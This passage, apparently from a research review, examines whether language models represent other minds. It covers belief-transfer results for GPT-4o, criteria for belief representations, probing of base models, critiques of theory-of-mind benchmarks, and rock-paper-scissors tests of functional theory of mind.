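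Muchovej, Royka and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind*, report how well GPT-4o's answers about fruit predicted its answers about films. Each situation in one version has a counterpart in the other, so a general model of minds should give matching answers. GPT-4o's inferences about beliefs carried over fairly well, with a correlation of 0.78. The correlation was lower for predicted actions (0.48) and joint inferences (0.39), and inferences about desires carried over hardly at all (0.18).

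Some of the mismatch in actions may come from wording. In the 2025 paper's prompts, the fruit question is which container John *would* take it from, while the film question is which screening Alex *should* go to. "Should" may prompt advice based on the films' real genres instead of what Alex believes about them. GPT-4o is also a post-trained model from 2024, so neither paper shows what training on prediction alone produces or how current models would do.

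### Criteria for belief, extended to other people's beliefs

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four criteria for deciding whether something inside a language model works like a belief of the model's own:

- **Accuracy.** It should usually be correct on questions where we would expect the model to know the answer.
- **Coherence.** It should be logically consistent, stay the same when a sentence is reworded, and work for combinations of sentences.
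- **Uniformity.** It should take the same form across subjects, so that a method for reading it in one subject works in others.
- **Use.** The model should rely on it to produce its output.

All four criteria are matters of degree, and Herrmann and Levinstein argue that none is enough alone. In their earlier work, probes that separated true from false statements with over 80% accuracy fell to 40–60% on sentences containing "not". Coherence alone is too weak because other properties satisfy it, such as being believed by most Westerners.

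Applying these criteria to what a network represents about Sean or Anna extends the original proposal. Accuracy then means that the representation matches what the character believes, whether or not that belief is true. Coherence applies to the network's account of the character. People can hold inconsistent beliefs, but a network shouldn't represent Sean as expecting the book in the box when the question uses "thinks" and in the basket when it uses "goes to get". Steele and colleagues explicitly take no position on whether their results meet the criteria.

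Base models meet the criterion of use best, at least for short texts: without its belief selector, OLMo 2 could not report beliefs at all. In another experiment from the companion paper, however, Qwen2.5-3B had to report an object's colour and apply a rule about who should receive objects of that colour. Changing the directions that controlled the reported colour never changed the model's answer about who should receive the object. If stated beliefs work the same way, the representation a network uses to report Anna's belief could differ from the one it uses to reason about her.

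The best base models report nearly all stated beliefs correctly in short texts but make many more mistakes on the stories about moved objects.

The evidence for uniformity is mixed. The slot works for colours and materials, and for both stated and inferred beliefs. But the ordering labels that Prakash and colleagues found took a different form in the restaurant stories than in stories like Noor's.

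The models do worst on coherence. Ten meaningless tokens disrupted the probes that Bortoletto and colleagues trained to read a character's belief, and the word "thinks" changed where, according to OLMo 2, a character believed the object was. Models also had trouble with uncertainty about beliefs. Given that someone *might* believe the cup is blue but actually believes it is red, they often answered "red" both when asked what the person might believe and when asked what the person does believe. However, Steele and colleagues found that a selector trained on "believes" also worked for "reckons" and "is convinced" in an instruction-tuned Qwen model.

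Even a representation that met all four criteria might not be specific to minds, since a selector for the contents of paintings could meet them too. To distinguish a model of minds from general machinery, we would also have to require that the representation depends on what the person could perceive and helps predict what the person will do. Base models show some of both properties in the texts about Carol and the stories about moved objects, but no experiment has traced a single representation from what a character saw to what the character does.

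### What the tests measure

Some of the disagreement is about what it means to have a theory of mind. Hu, Sosa and Ullman distinguish between giving the same answers as people and computing them in the same way. A stronger claim is that the computation works like a theory, using a model of how mental states cause actions that the reasoner can invert to explain behaviour. They compare tests of language models to the mirror test, in which an animal that sees a red dot in its reflection passes by touching its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to raise its arm whenever it detects a red dot. The robot would pass without recognising itself, but that wouldn't show that children also pass without recognising themselves.

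Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that tests can also make models look worse than they are. In one altered story from Shapira and colleagues, a hard drive holds audio files but its label "confusingly" says video, and the character's boss tells her to ignore the label. The word "confusingly" suggests that somebody will be confused, which may lead a reader to the wrong answer. Other alterations require physical knowledge or a longer chain of reasoning. Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend identifying such extra demands and testing them separately. They also suggest training models on text with and without words like "know" and "believe", which would show directly how much the models' performance depends on those verbs.

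Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) object in *Position: Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models* that most tests measure only whether models can predict what others will do. They call this literal theory of mind, and argue that researchers should test functional theory of mind, the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to another agent. In their simplest test, a model plays 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always makes the same move.

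The base version of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights predicted the opponent's move 96.8% of the time but played almost as badly as random. It fell short of perfect play by 0.97 points per round, compared with 1 point for random play. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have fallen short by only 0.05. A distilled DeepSeek reasoning model fell short by only 0.07 points, but it predicted just 64% of the opponent's moves.

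These results show that a model can predict an opponent's move without acting well on the prediction, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* calls a gap between knowing and doing. They are weaker evidence about whether a model represents minds, because predicting "rock" after a long run of rocks requires only continuing a pattern, and a base model has no training that would make it try to win. Even when Riemer and colleagues told a tuned Llama 3 model the opponent's next move, it played worse than a simple learning program that had to discover the rules by trial, so part of its problem was choosing a response, not predicting the opponent. Riemer and colleagues also say that adapting well doesn't require an explicit model of anyone's mental state.

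People may not always use such a model either. Hu, Sosa and Ullman describe rival accounts in which people simulate others using their own decision-making, or infer mental states directly from visible features. Tsvilodub and colleagues also note that people may sometimes replace explicit social reasoning with simpler heuristics. The word "thinks" influences human readers too, and they failed half of Strachan and colleagues' altered stories. If Fauconnier is right, people also use the same operation to handle beliefs and paintings. So a network's use of general mechanisms or verbal cues doesn't by itself rule out that it represents mental states.

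However, what a character saw affected people much more than it affected any of the 41 open models. Some human brain regions also respond more to false beliefs than to outdated photographs, which suggests that people have something beyond general machinery for outdated information. Steele and colleagues found no comparable distinction in language models, but their transfer test used short texts that stated each belief outright. A fairer comparison would use stories from which the model has to infer both a false belief and what an outdated photograph shows, then test whether directions that control its answers about the belief also control its answers about the photograph.
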